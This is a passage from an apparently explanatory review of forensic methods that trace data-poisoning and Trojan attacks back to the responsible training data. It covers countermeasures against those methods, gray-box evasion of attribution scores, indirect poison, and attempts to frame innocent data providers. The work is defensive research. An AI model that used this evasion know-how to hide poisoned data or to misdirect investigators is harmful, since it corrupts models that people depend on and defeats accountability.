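Shan and colleagues say that the most effective countermeasure lowered precision and recall by less than 4%, but in their own results, 10,000 helpers lowered the precision for Trojan by 5.7 percentage points. They also describe those helpers as 25% of the training data, although 10,000 is about 0.4% of VGGFace. The general pattern is still clear, but the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

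These countermeasures mostly target the clustering, but an attacker could target the unlearning test instead, and resistance to one set of countermeasures does not guarantee resistance to another. When Rose and colleagues combined two attacks on the unlearning test, unlearning almost never identified a lone attacker, although the gradient scores in UTrace nearly always did. They used unlearning to test one contributor at a time, so the result does not show exactly how well Shan and colleagues' full procedure would work.

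Hammoudeh and Lowd also ran a gray-box test, in which an attacker with only partial knowledge of the system optimises the poison to evade their scores. They report that their method remained effective. Evasion is hard under their threat model because the gradients at the checkpoints depend on a random seed that the attacker does not know. If the poison's gradients never align with the event's, the attack loses its direct effect on the model. Poison that works indirectly, by changing how clean samples affect the model, might still evade the method.

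The people who designed the methods also ran both sets of tests, and outsiders often find attacks that the designers did not think of. Shan and colleagues say that stronger attacks routinely break defences soon after they are published. Attackers may also try to manipulate attribution scores, so an investigator shouldn't let any single score decide a case.

An attacker may also try to make the investigation blame someone else. Shan and colleagues expect this to be difficult, because the attacker has to cause the failure and also make an innocent provider's data look responsible. They say this would require access to the training data, and they leave the problem for future work. When a model trains on public data, many people have that access. The precision figures from their tests don't cover this case, because the attackers in those tests were trying to hide their own samples rather than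 incriminate anyone else's.
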